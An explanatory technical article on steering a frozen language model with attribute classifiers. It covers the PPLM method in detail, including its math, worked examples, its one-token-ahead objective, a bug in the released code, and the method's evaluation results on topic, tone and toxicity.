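# Steering a Frozen Language Model with Attribute Classifiers, and the Limits of Looking One Token Ahead

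## Background on language models and steering

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to produce text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a topic, a positive tone or a rhyme at the end of a line. The obvious method is to train the model further on text with that attribute. Another method requires less training. It keeps the model frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, and uses a small classifier, a program that scores how strongly a text has the attribute, to adjust the model's computations as it generates text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example of this approach, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM).

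### How a language model produces text

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Common English words are usually single tokens, but the German word *Trägheit* (inertia) takes three in an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The text so far is the prefix, and the text still to come is the continuation.

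The model first computes logits, raw scores that can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score u and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", and tends to produce dull, repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "that" about one time in twelve. Dividing the logits by a temperature between 0 and 1 before the softmax gives results between these two methods. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1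 it rises to 0.95.

The chosen token joins the prefix and the model computes a fresh distribution. If "all" came out, "the" now has probability 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" was 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text x of any length:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

This equation is an identity. If the next-token probabilities are right, sampling one token at a time produces whole texts with exactly the right frequencies, including texts whose endings resolve what their beginnings set up. So generating from left to right does not by itself prevent a method from accounting for how the text will continue.

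Hidden activations are the numbers a language model computes between reading the prefix and producing the logits. Most current language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers, and each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. For a new token, the layer compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones, weights each earlier token by how well it matches, and mixes their values using those weights. The keys and values of old tokens don't change, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. Earlier text affects later text only through this cache and the newest token, which Dathathri and colleagues give as their reason for modifying the cache. Changing the stored numbers shifts later predictions, even though the model's weights and the prefix stay the same.

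### The distribution one wants

An attribute model is whatever scores a text for the attribute. It can be a trained classifier or just a list of topic words. Write p(a|x) for the probability it gives that text x has attribute a. The language model supplies p(x), how likely the text was in the first place, and Bayes' rule joins the two:

p(x|a) = p(x) p(a|x) / p(a), or for short p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

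In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) use the usual statistical terms, calling p(x) the prior, p(a|x) the likelihood and p(x|a) the posterior. The divisor p(a), which they write as Z, is the probability that a text from the unsteered model has the attribute.

Suppose a model could finish "The soup" in only three ways, and a classifier scored each for positive tone.

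| Finished sentence | p(x) | p(a\|x) | Product | p(x\|a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup arrived at noon. | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.500 |
| The soup was cold and greasy. | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| The soup was superb. | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.375 |

The products add up to 0.24, which is Z, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The probability of the praise rises from 0.10 to 0.375, but the bland sentence is still the most likely because the target depends on the model's probability as well as the classifier's score. A user who wants more positive text can raise the classifier's score to a power. Squaring it increases the probability of the praise to 0.75 and reduces that of the bland sentence to 0.22.

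Stronger steering moves the output further from what the model would have produced without it. KL divergence measures this shift as the average, over texts from the steered distribution, of the logarithm of the steered probability divided by the original one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the soup example it is 0.30 for the plain Bayes target and 1.22 for the squared version, using natural logarithms. Perplexity measures how hard a single text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, but so does repetitive text.

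Real models choose among far more than three possible texts, and the number grows exponentially with length. Xefteri and colleagues note that computing Z, or sampling exactly from the posterior, is intractable in general. The formula also scores finished texts, whereas the model must choose one token at a time. Making that choice exactly requires the probability, for each candidate token, that the finished text will have the attribute if that token is chosen.

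### Drafting and discarding

Rejection sampling is simple and exact, and it needs only the model's output, but it can take a lot of computation. In the form described in *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (2024), it lets the model finish a text, keeps the text with probability p(a|x), and otherwise discards it and starts again. In 100 rounds on the soup example, it keeps on average the bland sentence 12 times, the complaint 3 times and the praise 9 times, and discards the other 76 drafts. The shares among the 24 kept texts are one half, one eighth and three eighths, which match the last column of the table.

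The drawback is that most drafts are discarded. Keeping one text takes 1/Z drafts on average, here about four. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use the same result for drawing single tokens. They add that for a yes-or-no condition, the KL divergence between the constrained and the original distribution equals −log Z. The average number of drafts therefore grows exponentially with this divergence. If one text in a hundred has the desired attribute, the divergence is about 4.6 and keeping one text takes a hundred drafts on average.

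The number of drafts needed to get an acceptable one depends on the attribute. In a study by Dathathri and colleagues, readers judged 11.1 percent of unsteered passages from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to be on a given topic. Getting an on-topic passage would therefore take about nine drafts on average, which is only a nuisance. For text that must obey a formal grammar, such as program code, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) puts the acceptance rate below 1 percent in many domains. Each added condition multiplies the number of drafts needed. If each of ten lines independently has a one-in-twenty chance of rhyming as required, a complete poem takes about ten trillion drafts on average.

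Parys and colleagues reduce wasted samples by recording every prefix that can no longer lead to a valid text and never drawing it again, which keeps the results exact. This works well for grammars, where one misplaced symbol makes the text invalid. It would help little with tone, because a text can still end cheerfully after almost any opening.

### Retraining, and reasons to avoid it

The main alternatives in 2019 trained the attribute into the model's weights. For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters from scratch. Each training text begins with a control code, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews, and the model learns p(x|c), the probability of a text given its code. Given the opening "A knife", the model writes about a scream and a spider when the code is Horror, and about a satisfied customer, with a rating of 4.0, when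 the code is Reviews.

The chain rule holds for p(x|c) just as it does for p(x), and CTRL learns each next-token probability from documents that belong to the code from start to finish. Its probabilities therefore already reflect the attribute of the whole document, which is an advantage over adding a classifier after training. Training took 140 gigabytes of text and about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips. The developers also had to choose the codes before training, so the model has no code for any other attribute a user might want.

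Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, takes less compute than training a new one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text, a second model scores it, and training adjusts the weights towards higher scores. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned only for positive sentiment, with no penalty on its KL divergence from the original, reached a score equivalent to 99.97 percent positive with output like "easily easily easily". The usual remedy is to include that penalty. Methods for steering frozen models carry the same risk and often use a similar penalty.

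Researchers usually leave the weights frozen because training them takes a lot of computing resources. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) calls full fine-tuning highly effective but "very resource-intensive". Fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as running the model, and it produces a separate model for each attribute. Dathathri and colleagues count 345 million trained parameters for a fine-tuned GPT-2, compared with roughly a thousand per attribute for their own classifiers and none for their word lists.

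This argument is somewhat weaker now. Lighter forms of fine-tuning train only a small set of added numbers, such as a few vectors placed before the input, so storing a separate set for each attribute takes little space. Prompting, which just asks for the attribute in words, needs even fewer resources. It often works for topic and tone on models trained to follow instructions. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Tokens* that small changes of wording can change the results a good deal, and Xefteri and colleagues found that GPT-4 had difficulty producing sentences with a prescribed grammatical structure.

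The other reason is that many companies keep their models' weights private and let outsiders use the models only through an app or a programming interface, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. An outsider then cannot access the model's activations, and can retrain it only if the company offers that as a service. The outsider can still steer the output using next-token probabilities if the interface reports them, but if it returns only text, the remaining options are prompting and discarding unwanted drafts. PPLM leaves the model's weights frozen, but it needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot steer a model closed in this way.

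### An idea from image generation

The name and the basic recipe of PPLM come from work on pictures. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, joined an image generator to a separate, replaceable classifier and sampled from the product p(x)p(y|x), where x is an image and y a class such as "volcano". Their method relies on gradients. The gradient of a score lists, for each number that feeds into it, how fast the score rises as that number rises, so a small step along the gradient raises the score. Starting from some image, the method repeats one update:

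new x = x + ε₁ × (gradient of log p(x)) + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(y|x)) + noise

The first gradient moves the image towards ones that look realistic, the second moves it towards ones that the classifier assigns to the class, and the noise keeps the results varied. Without the realism term, the procedure drifts to "fooling" images, which are unrecognisable patterns that the classifier labels with high confidence, similar to "easily easily easily" in text. The most successful versions update a compressed code from which the generator builds the image, rather than updating the pixels directly.

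The approach was appealing because its parts could be swapped. In an earlier method from the same line of work, researchers attached a classifier for places to a generator trained on one photo collection, and the generator could then produce images of ballrooms and jail cells, which were not in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues expected the approach to work on other kinds of data, and Dathathri and colleagues, including Jason Yosinski from the original team, applied it to text.

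The image method is harder to apply to text for two reasons. Words are discrete, so a gradient cannot nudge "cold" towards "superb", and PPLM instead takes its steps in the hidden activations, which vary smoothly. More seriously, the image method revises an entire picture repeatedly, and its classifier scores a complete image each time. PPLM does not revise a token once it has moved on to the next, so its classifier has only a fragment of the text to score.

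### Two places to intervene

Methods that steer a frozen model during generation mostly act at one of two points. Some change the hidden activations, which the model's remaining layers then turn into logits. Others leave the activations unchanged, multiply the model's next-token probabilities by a guide's scores, and rescale the results to sum to one. *LaPA²* (2025) illustrates this distinction with PPLM, which uses a classifier's gradients to shift hidden states, and FUDGE (2021), which adjusts token probabilities by Bayes' rule. Wang and colleagues likewise separate "latent space manipulation" from decoding. But Lorandi and Belz classify PPLM as a method that changes the token distribution, presumably because altered activations affect the text only through token probabilities.

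Following a gradient into the activations requires access to the model's internals and backward passes through its layers at every token. Reweighting requires only the model's output probabilities, but the guide must score each candidate token. If a classifier scores the text only up to the next token, its guidance extends no further than that token under either method.

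## How PPLM steers by changing hidden activations

PPLM steers the model by changing its key-value cache. Before each new token, it makes a trial prediction, scores that prediction with the attribute model, and shifts the cached numbers in the direction that raises the score. It then predicts again from the altered cache and samples a token. Dathathri and colleagues describe the shifts as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". For example, the prefix "The issue focused" stays the same, but the model continues it roughly as if it had come from an article about science.

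### One step of the algorithm

Let H stand for the cache. The version of GPT-2 in the experiments has 24 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers apiece for every token, so each token adds 49,152 numbers to H. PPLM adds a correction ΔH, which has one entry for each number in H and starts at zero. It then produces a token as follows:

1. The newest token passes forward through the model together with H + ΔH. This gives hidden activations and a set of next-token probabilities.
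2. The attribute model uses these to compute its score, log p(a|x).
3. A backward pass runs from that score through the layers to the cache. It gives g, the gradient of the score with respect to ΔH.
4. PPLM moves ΔH a small step along the gradient and returns to the first stage. It makes 3 to 10 of these updates.
5. A last forward pass with the finished H + ΔH gives new logits, the softmax turns them into probabilities, and PPLM samples the token.

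The update in the fourth stage is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ,  where g = ∇_ΔH log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The exponent γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step's length. With γ = 1, which Dathathri and colleagues use for sentiment, every step has length α, however steeply the score is changing. PPLM computes ‖g‖ separately for each layer, so a layer with very large gradients doesn't dominate the update.

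The step size is the main control on steering strength. Setting it to zero gives back the original GPT-2, as Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues note in the instructions for their code. PPLM steers away from an attribute, such as toxic language, by following the gradient in the opposite direction.

PPLM is modeled on an image-generation method by Nguyen and colleagues, whose update adds random noise. Uber's *run_pplm.py*, the program released for PPLM, adds no noise to the cache. The only randomness comes from sampling the tokens, and the updates stop after a fixed number of steps. PPLM therefore targets the distribution p(x)p(a|x) but does not sample from it exactly.

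### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the gradient step acts directly on the logits. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with logits of 2 for "the", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rocket", and the attribute model is a list with one word, "rocket". The score is then the logarithm of the probability of "rocket". The gradient of that score is 1 − p for the logit of "rocket" itself and −p for each other logit, where p is the probability of the word in question. One step of size 1, without normalisation, gives these results:

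| | the | dog | rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Gradient | −0.665 | −0.245 | +0.910 |
| New logit | 1.335 | 0.755 | 0.910 |
| New probability | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.295 |

The probability of "rocket" has more than tripled. A second step raises it to 0.55 and a third to 0.71. The probability of "dog" rises slightly in the first step even though its logit falls, because the logit of "the" falls further.

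In PPLM the gradient continues past the logits into the cache. A step on the logits can favour only the listed words, but the cached numbers affect the logits of the whole vocabulary, so a change that makes "rocket" more likely may also make "orbit" or "launch" more likely. Dathathri and colleagues found this in their samples. When they steered "The issue focused" towards science, "question" and "philosophers" came before "laws", the first word from their science list to appear.

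### Keeping the text fluent

If PPLM followed only the attribute score, it would soon produce text equivalent to the fooling images from the earlier work. Uber, where most of PPLM's developers worked, gives the example "great great great great great" for a model steered only towards positivity. PPLM has two safeguards against this, both of which use the unmodified model's predictions.

The first is a penalty on KL divergence. Write p for the next-token distribution of the unmodified model and p̃ for the distribution from the altered cache. PPLM follows the gradient of

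log p(a|x) − 0.01 × KL(p̃ ‖ p)

A weight of 0.01 makes the penalty very small. In the toy example, the first step raises the score by 1.19 and produces a divergence of 0.18, so the penalty is only 0.0018. The penalty remains small relative to the gain even if steering moves all the probability onto the listed words while keeping their proportions. If those words started with a total probability of S, the score rises by −log S. The divergence is also −log S, by the result on yes-or-no conditions that Lipkin and colleagues use, so the penalty cancels just 1 percent of the gain. A program that maximised this objective would make the next token a listed word almost every time, and PPLM avoids that largely by stopping after a few small steps.

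The second safeguard acts after the softmax and leaves the cache alone. PPLM samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

final probability ∝ p̃^γ_gm × p^(1 − γ_gm)

Setting the exponent γ_gm to 1 would use only the altered distribution, and setting it to 0 would use only the original. Dathathri and colleagues found that values between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Taking this geometric mean is the same as averaging the two sets of logits with weights γ_gm and 1 − γ_gm. At 0.9, the mixing lowers the probability of "rocket" after one step from 0.295 to 0.267.

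At these settings, the geometric mean only mildly penalises words that the original model gives a very low probability. If the altered model gives a word a probability of one half and the original gives it one in a million, the word keeps about 27 percent of its altered weight before rescaling. PPLM then samples only from the ten most probable tokens, so an unlikely word must rank among those ten to appear.

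These safeguards work only while the steps stay small. In one series of samples, Dathathri and colleagues steered the prefix "The potato" towards science and varied only the step size. At 0.0001, the passage described the potato as a food plant. At 0.01, the usual setting for topics, it described a supposed finding about potatoes by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, it contained one sentence about a "laboratory experiment" before breaking down into "experiment experiment experiment". Some samples at 0.03 also broke down while others stayed coherent, so there is no sharp threshold.

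The safeguards probably become weaker once a repetition has begun. Uber's program computes the reference distribution p from the text generated so far, including any words that steering has introduced. After "experiment experiment experiment", the unmodified GPT-2 is likely to predict another "experiment", since language models tend to continue repetitions. A high probability for that word then produces little divergence, and the geometric mean does little to reduce that probability.

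In their instructions, Dathathri and colleagues suggest reducing repetition by using a smaller step size, a larger KL weight, or a lower fusion exponent, or by stopping the updates after a set number of tokens. In the paper, stopping after 20 tokens kept samples from filling up with the word "experiment" or "science".

The number of updates matters as well as their size. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues, and varied both settings together. Replies lost their fluency once both settings passed a threshold. The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the right tone was narrower for negative replies than for positive ones. Unsteered DialoGPT already leaned towards positive replies, which Madotto and colleagues attribute to its developers' filtering of toxic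 material from the training data. Negative replies therefore needed stronger steering, which brought them closer to the threshold where fluency was lost.

### What carries over to later tokens

PPLM resets ΔH to zero before each new token but keeps the changes it has already made to the cache. In Uber's program, the final forward pass returns a cache that includes the altered keys and values, and the program uses that cache to start the next token. The newest token's own keys and values also come from a computation that used the altered cache. Steering therefore accumulates, and its effects continue even if the updates stop after 20 tokens. The topic would partly persist anyway, because the text now contains words about it.

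For word lists, Dathathri and colleagues limit this accumulation by changing only the cache entries of the five most recent tokens, so each token's entries go through at most five rounds of updates. They found that this produced more fluent text. With a trained classifier, PPLM updates the entries of every token so far.

The released program doesn't match this description. It selects entries by multiplying the gradient by a mask of ones and zeros, and it places the ones at the beginning of the token sequence. A window of five therefore selects the first five tokens of the text, including the opening marker. Those entries change before every new token for as long as the updates continue, so the limit of five rounds no longer holds. It is worth checking this setting before using the program to study how PPLM's changes build up.

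### Word lists as attribute models

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, a list of words about a topic in no particular order. Its score is the logarithm of their summed next-token probabilities:

log p(a|x) = log (p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(w_k))

Dathathri and colleagues took word lists for seven topics from an educational website. The space list has 18 words, such as "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut", and the science list has 48.

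The formula favours listed words that are already probable. If S is the sum inside the logarithm, the gradient on the logit of a listed word with probability p is p(1/S − 1), so the push on each word is proportional to its current probability. A listed word with probability 0.009 gets nine times the push of one with probability 0.001. This is consistent with ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022), which describes a focus on common English words and tries to reduce it by weighting the words differently. The formula also suggests how repetition can develop, because a word that becomes more probable after it first appears then gets a larger share of the push.

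The score also ignores what a word means in context, so "space" counts towards the topic of astronomy even when it means room in a restaurant. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the prompt "The pizza" towards space, with a step size two or three times the usual one, the model wrote about a restaurant with "two additional space spaces, including space for an outdoor space space".

The formula uses the probabilities of single tokens, so it can't score a word made of several tokens. Uber's program drops such words from the list. It could instead raise the probability of a word's first token, but many unrelated words may begin with the same token, and the score wouldn't indicate whether the intended word would follow.

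The larger problem is that the formula doesn't match the researchers' goal. They say a listed word should appear at least once in the passage, not necessarily at every step, but the score rises whenever the next token is more likely to be a listed word. If each token independently had a 5 percent chance of being a listed word, a 50-token passage would have about a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. The score would still increase if that 5 percent were raised at any token, including one just after a listed word.

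For word lists, Dathathri and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing by the largest gradient length so far in the text, raised to the power γ, instead of the current gradient length. A weak gradient then leads to a small step, which they expect where a listed word is unlikely to fit. In the toy example, the gradient on the logits does the opposite. Its length falls from 1.15 to 0.55 as the probability of "rocket" rises from 0.09 to 0.55. Whether their expectation holds in PPLM therefore depends on how strongly the cache affects the listed words' logits at each point. In either case, the adjustment changes only the length of the step. The score does not depend on whether the passage has already met its target.

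Users can combine several topics, and the program adds up the scores of their word lists. For three lists with no words in common, the sum is highest when the next token has a one-third chance of coming from each list. A writer asked to cover winter, politics and cooking would more naturally do so in different sentences, but a score for the next token can represent the request only by splitting that token's probability among the three topics.

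### Classifiers and the averaged next token

Tone is harder to express as a list of words, so for sentiment PPLM uses a trained classifier. The classifier takes the activations from GPT-2's last layer, averages them over all the tokens, and applies a single layer of weights:

p(a|x) = softmax(W ō + b),  where ō = (o₁ + … + o_n) / n

Each class has 1,024 weights and one constant. The sentiment classifier has five classes, from very negative to very positive, so it has 5,125 parameters. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on complete, labelled sentences from film reviews, but during steering it scores the text so far plus one more token.

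That extra token creates a technical problem, because PPLM has to adjust the cache before it has chosen the token. If it sampled one to complete the input, the gradient would have no path back to the cache, because words are discrete. PPLM instead feeds the model a stand-in. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input, and the stand-in is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the altered next-token probabilities:

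ē = Σ_w p̃(w) × e(w)

After the first step in the toy example, the stand-in would be 0.452 times the embedding of "the", plus 0.253 times that of "dog", plus 0.295 times that of "rocket". No word has this embedding, but the mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can pass through it. The model computes an activation for the stand-in, the classifier includes it in the average, and the gradient of the resulting score gives the direction in which to shift the probabilities.

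Dathathri and colleagues call the estimate biased. A network's output for an average input generally differs from the average of its outputs. If two equally likely words had embeddings of −1 and +1 and a network squared its input, each word would give 1, but their average embedding of 0 would give 0. They considered two established alternatives: REINFORCE, which samples tokens and estimates the gradient from their scores, and the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise to the logits and replaces the choice of a token with a smooth approximation. They rejected both because either would slow the optimisation.

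Uber's program treats the activations of the existing text as fixed when it computes the classifier's gradient, and it processes the stand-in with the unaltered cache. A change to ΔH can therefore improve the score only by changing the probabilities of the next token. This is sensible because PPLM could otherwise raise its score by altering the internal representation of words already on the page, which would not benefit a reader.

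As the text grows, each new token has less effect on the average ō. In a passage of 100 tokens, the next token contributes only one hundredth of ō, so even a strongly positive word changes the score only slightly. This shrinks the gradient, but the normalisation compensates. With γ = 1, each step still has length α, so PPLM steers about as strongly at the hundredth token as at the fifth.

### The greedy choice

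In both kinds of attribute model, the score stops at the next token. For a word list this follows directly from the formula, which contains only next-token probabilities. For the classifier, Dathathri and colleagues write the objective as

log p(a|x) = log f(o_:t+1, o_t+2)

where f is the classifier, o_:t+1 stands for the activations of the text so far, and o_t+2 is the activation that the model computes once the next token is in place. They acknowledge that the loss "is a function of the entire sequence" but say that they "adopt a greedy approach", in which they consider changes only to the next token. This is a one-step objective.

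The PPLM paper supports this choice only by citing precedents. These are HotFlip (2018), which fools text classifiers by changing single characters or words, and the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues (2019), which are short strings that provoke bad output from a model. The comparison is imperfect because those methods change one piece at a time in an existing input and can score the complete input after each change. When PPLM makes its change, the rest of the text doesn't exist yet, so scoring the complete text would require generating or estimating a continuation for every update. PPLM is already slow because it needs several forward and backward passes per token.

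Dathathri and colleagues do give reasons for a different decision, which is how strongly to pursue the one-step score. Maximizing it fully would mean always picking the next token that the classifier scored highest. They reject this because it would reduce the variety of the text and could make it degenerate. Instead, they shift the whole distribution towards tokens with a higher expected score and then sample from it.

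Calling PPLM "greedy" can therefore mislead, because the word describes the score used to shape the distribution, whereas greedy decoding is a rule for choosing a token from it. PPLM samples tokens in these experiments, and replacing sampling with another rule would leave the score unchanged.

An update affects more than the next token, because the altered cache and the chosen word both influence later predictions. A shift towards science at one token can make scientific words more likely for many tokens afterwards. But PPLM selects the shift without estimating these later effects, so they may help or harm the finished text. They will often help when the goal is to stay on one topic. Steering is harder when the attribute depends on how a sentence ends.

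### The horizon setting in the released code

The released program has a setting, "horizon_length", that could extend the objective. It is described as "Length of future to optimize over" and defaults to 1, which matches the objective in the paper. With a higher value, the program adds more stand-in tokens before it calls the classifier. The setting does not affect word lists, because the program computes their score before it reaches that part of the code.

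For almost two years, higher horizon values didn't do what the description suggests. An older copy of Uber AI's *run_pplm.py* computes the next token's probabilities once, then feeds the same averaged token into the model on every pass. With a horizon of three, the classifier scores the text followed by three copies of that averaged token. If the next token were certain to be "very", the classifier would score the text followed by "very very very".

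The later version predicts a new distribution after each stand-in and uses it to make the next one. Hugging Face distributes this code in its library of language models, and its listing for the PPLM folder by Dathathri and colleagues dates the correction to 14 October 2021. The two versions behave identically at the default horizon of 1, so the error wouldn't have affected anyone who kept that setting. It would have affected an experiment that raised the horizon in the older version to test whether looking further ahead helps, because the extra tokens carried no new prediction.

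Even the corrected version gives only a rough view of future text, because each stand-in blends all the possible next words and the following prediction starts from that blend. If the text could continue equally well with "was superb" or "arrived cold", the program follows a mixture of "was" and "arrived", then a mixture of whatever the model predicts after that.

### Choosing among finished passages

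PPLM's attribute model supplies gradients during generation, and it can also rank completed passages. In the main experiments, Dathathri and colleagues generated ten steered passages at a time, discarded the repetitive ones, and kept those with the highest attribute scores. They measured repetition by averaging the shares of distinct single words, word pairs and word triples in each passage, and rejected any passage whose average fell below 0.85 for topics or 0.9 for sentiment.

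The settings differ by task, although the KL weight is 0.01 throughout:

| Task | Updates per token | Step size α | Exponent γ | Fusion exponent | Passages per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Six other topics | 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Positive or negative tone | 10 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Avoiding toxic language | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |

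These values don't transfer directly to the main version of the released code, which uses a different copy of GPT-2 and a different classifier. The developers say its best settings differ from the paper's by roughly a factor of five, so a comparison that runs the newer code with the paper's settings may make PPLM look worse than it is.

Ranking is a form of drafting and discarding in which the drafts are already more likely to have the attribute. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues kept the three best passages from one batch of ten. For sentiment, they selected more strictly, keeping only the best passage from each of three batches. A passage that starts badly and ends well can still be selected, although the one-step gradient can't plan for its ending. But ranking can only choose among the endings PPLM produced, and it doesn't influence how the earlier tokens are chosen. In the experiment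 on toxic language, they generated a single passage each time, so the result depended only on the one-step updates.

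## What PPLM achieved in tests and what it cost

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters). They compared plain GPT-2 with three variants. The first used only ranking, which keeps the highest-scoring of ten plain GPT-2 drafts. The second used only activation updates, and the third combined the two.

The topic test used 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary", with three passages per opening for each of the seven word lists, or 420 passages per variant. Nine hired annotators read the passages in pairs without knowing which variant had produced them. Three annotators judged each pair, marking whether one passage, both or neither fitted the topic and rating fluency from 1 to 5. The sentiment test used the same procedure with 15 openings, such as "The chicken", and 45 passages for each of two tones.

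| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic test) | Right tone | Fluency (tone test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Updates and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its running text swaps the 11.1 and the 15.8.

### Gradients against ranking

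For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the updates. They added 35.8 percentage points on their own, while ranking added fewer than five, whether or not the updates were used. One reason is that only about one in ten plain drafts was on topic, and the procedure had to pick three of the ten. If every topic had the average rate, even perfect ranking would have reached only about 36 percent. The actual ranking reached 15.8 percent, so the word-list score was also a poor measure of whether a finished passage was on topic.

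For tone, ranking alone did as well as updates alone, but the average hides a large difference between the two tones:

| Variant | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 3.7% | 34.8% |
| Ranking only | 28.1% | 54.8% |
| Updates only | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Updates and ranking | 74.8% | 72.6% |

The updates helped a great deal with positive passages, which annotators rarely found in plain GPT-2's output, but added only three points for negative passages, which it already wrote fairly often. The results for clickbait resembled those for negative passages. Updates alone lowered the success rate from 36.3 to 33.3 percent, but updates with ranking raised it to 60.7 percent.

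This is probably because the updates improve some drafts and ruin others. With updates alone, fluency in the tone test fell from 3.54 to 2.79, and readers may not recognize any tone in a garbled passage. Adding ranking brought fluency back up to 3.29. The 73.7 percent figure for tone comes from PPLM choosing from ten drafts, so a user who generates one passage should expect something closer to 39.6 percent.

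The percentages also depend somewhat on what the annotators compared. Full PPLM scored 51.7 percent for topic in the ablation, but 47.8 percent on the same topics and openings when its passages appeared beside those of another method. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, including those between PPLM and CTRL, the much larger model that Keskar and colleagues trained with control codes. PPLM led by 56 to 50 percent on the five topics for which CTRL had a suitable code, and CTRL led by 76.7 to 70 percent on tone. Roughly matching CTRL was still a good result for a method that trains almost nothing.

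Dathathri and colleagues go further and conclude that shifting activations is more effective than reweighting the output, but their comparison with weighted decoding, a simple form of token reweighting, doesn't establish this. PPLM scored 47.8 percent on topic and 61.1 percent on tone, against 35.7 and 18.9 percent for weighted decoding. However, PPLM had its ten drafts to choose from, and the two methods steered with different strengths. For tone, weighted decoding multiplied each candidate token's probability by the classifier's raw score. One more token barely changes that score, so all the candidates got nearly the same weight. Raising the score to a high power would have strengthened the steering, much as PPLM's gradient normalisation does.

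### Toxic language

To test steering away from toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues had four volunteers label passages as toxic or not, with 50 steered and 50 unsteered passages per prompt. Ten prompts were adversarial triggers, nonsense strings that a search program had tuned to make GPT-2 produce racist text. On these, PPLM cut the share of passages labeled toxic from 63.6 to 4.6 percent.

The other three prompts were the single words "Asians", "Jews" and "Blacks". The share of toxic passages went from 10, 12 and 8 percent to 6, 4 and 10 percent, respectively. Each change is only one to four passages out of 50, and none is statistically significant. Across all three prompts, the number of toxic passages fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, which could still easily be chance.

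The result on triggers is too large to be chance, but it may overstate how much the classifier helps. The search program fits a trigger to the exact computations of the unmodified model, so any sizeable change to the activations, in any direction, might weaken the trigger. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much the gradient contributes.

Later tests used ordinary web text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) split 100,000 sentences in half and gave models the first halves as prompts. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, estimated the probability that each continuation of up to 20 tokens was toxic. The standard measures are the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

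Two other groups ran PPLM on these prompts the following year. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used it as a baseline for their own method, which reweights tokens with the help of fine-tuned language models. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested it at DeepMind, and PPLM's first author was one of them. The results for non-toxic prompts differ widely:

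| Test | Model steered by PPLM | Average highest score | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 0.51 → 0.32 | 48% → 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 0.527 → 0.520 | 52.0% → 51.8% |
| Welbl and colleagues | Transformer-XL, 1.4 billion | 0.47 → 0.37 | 44% → 25% |

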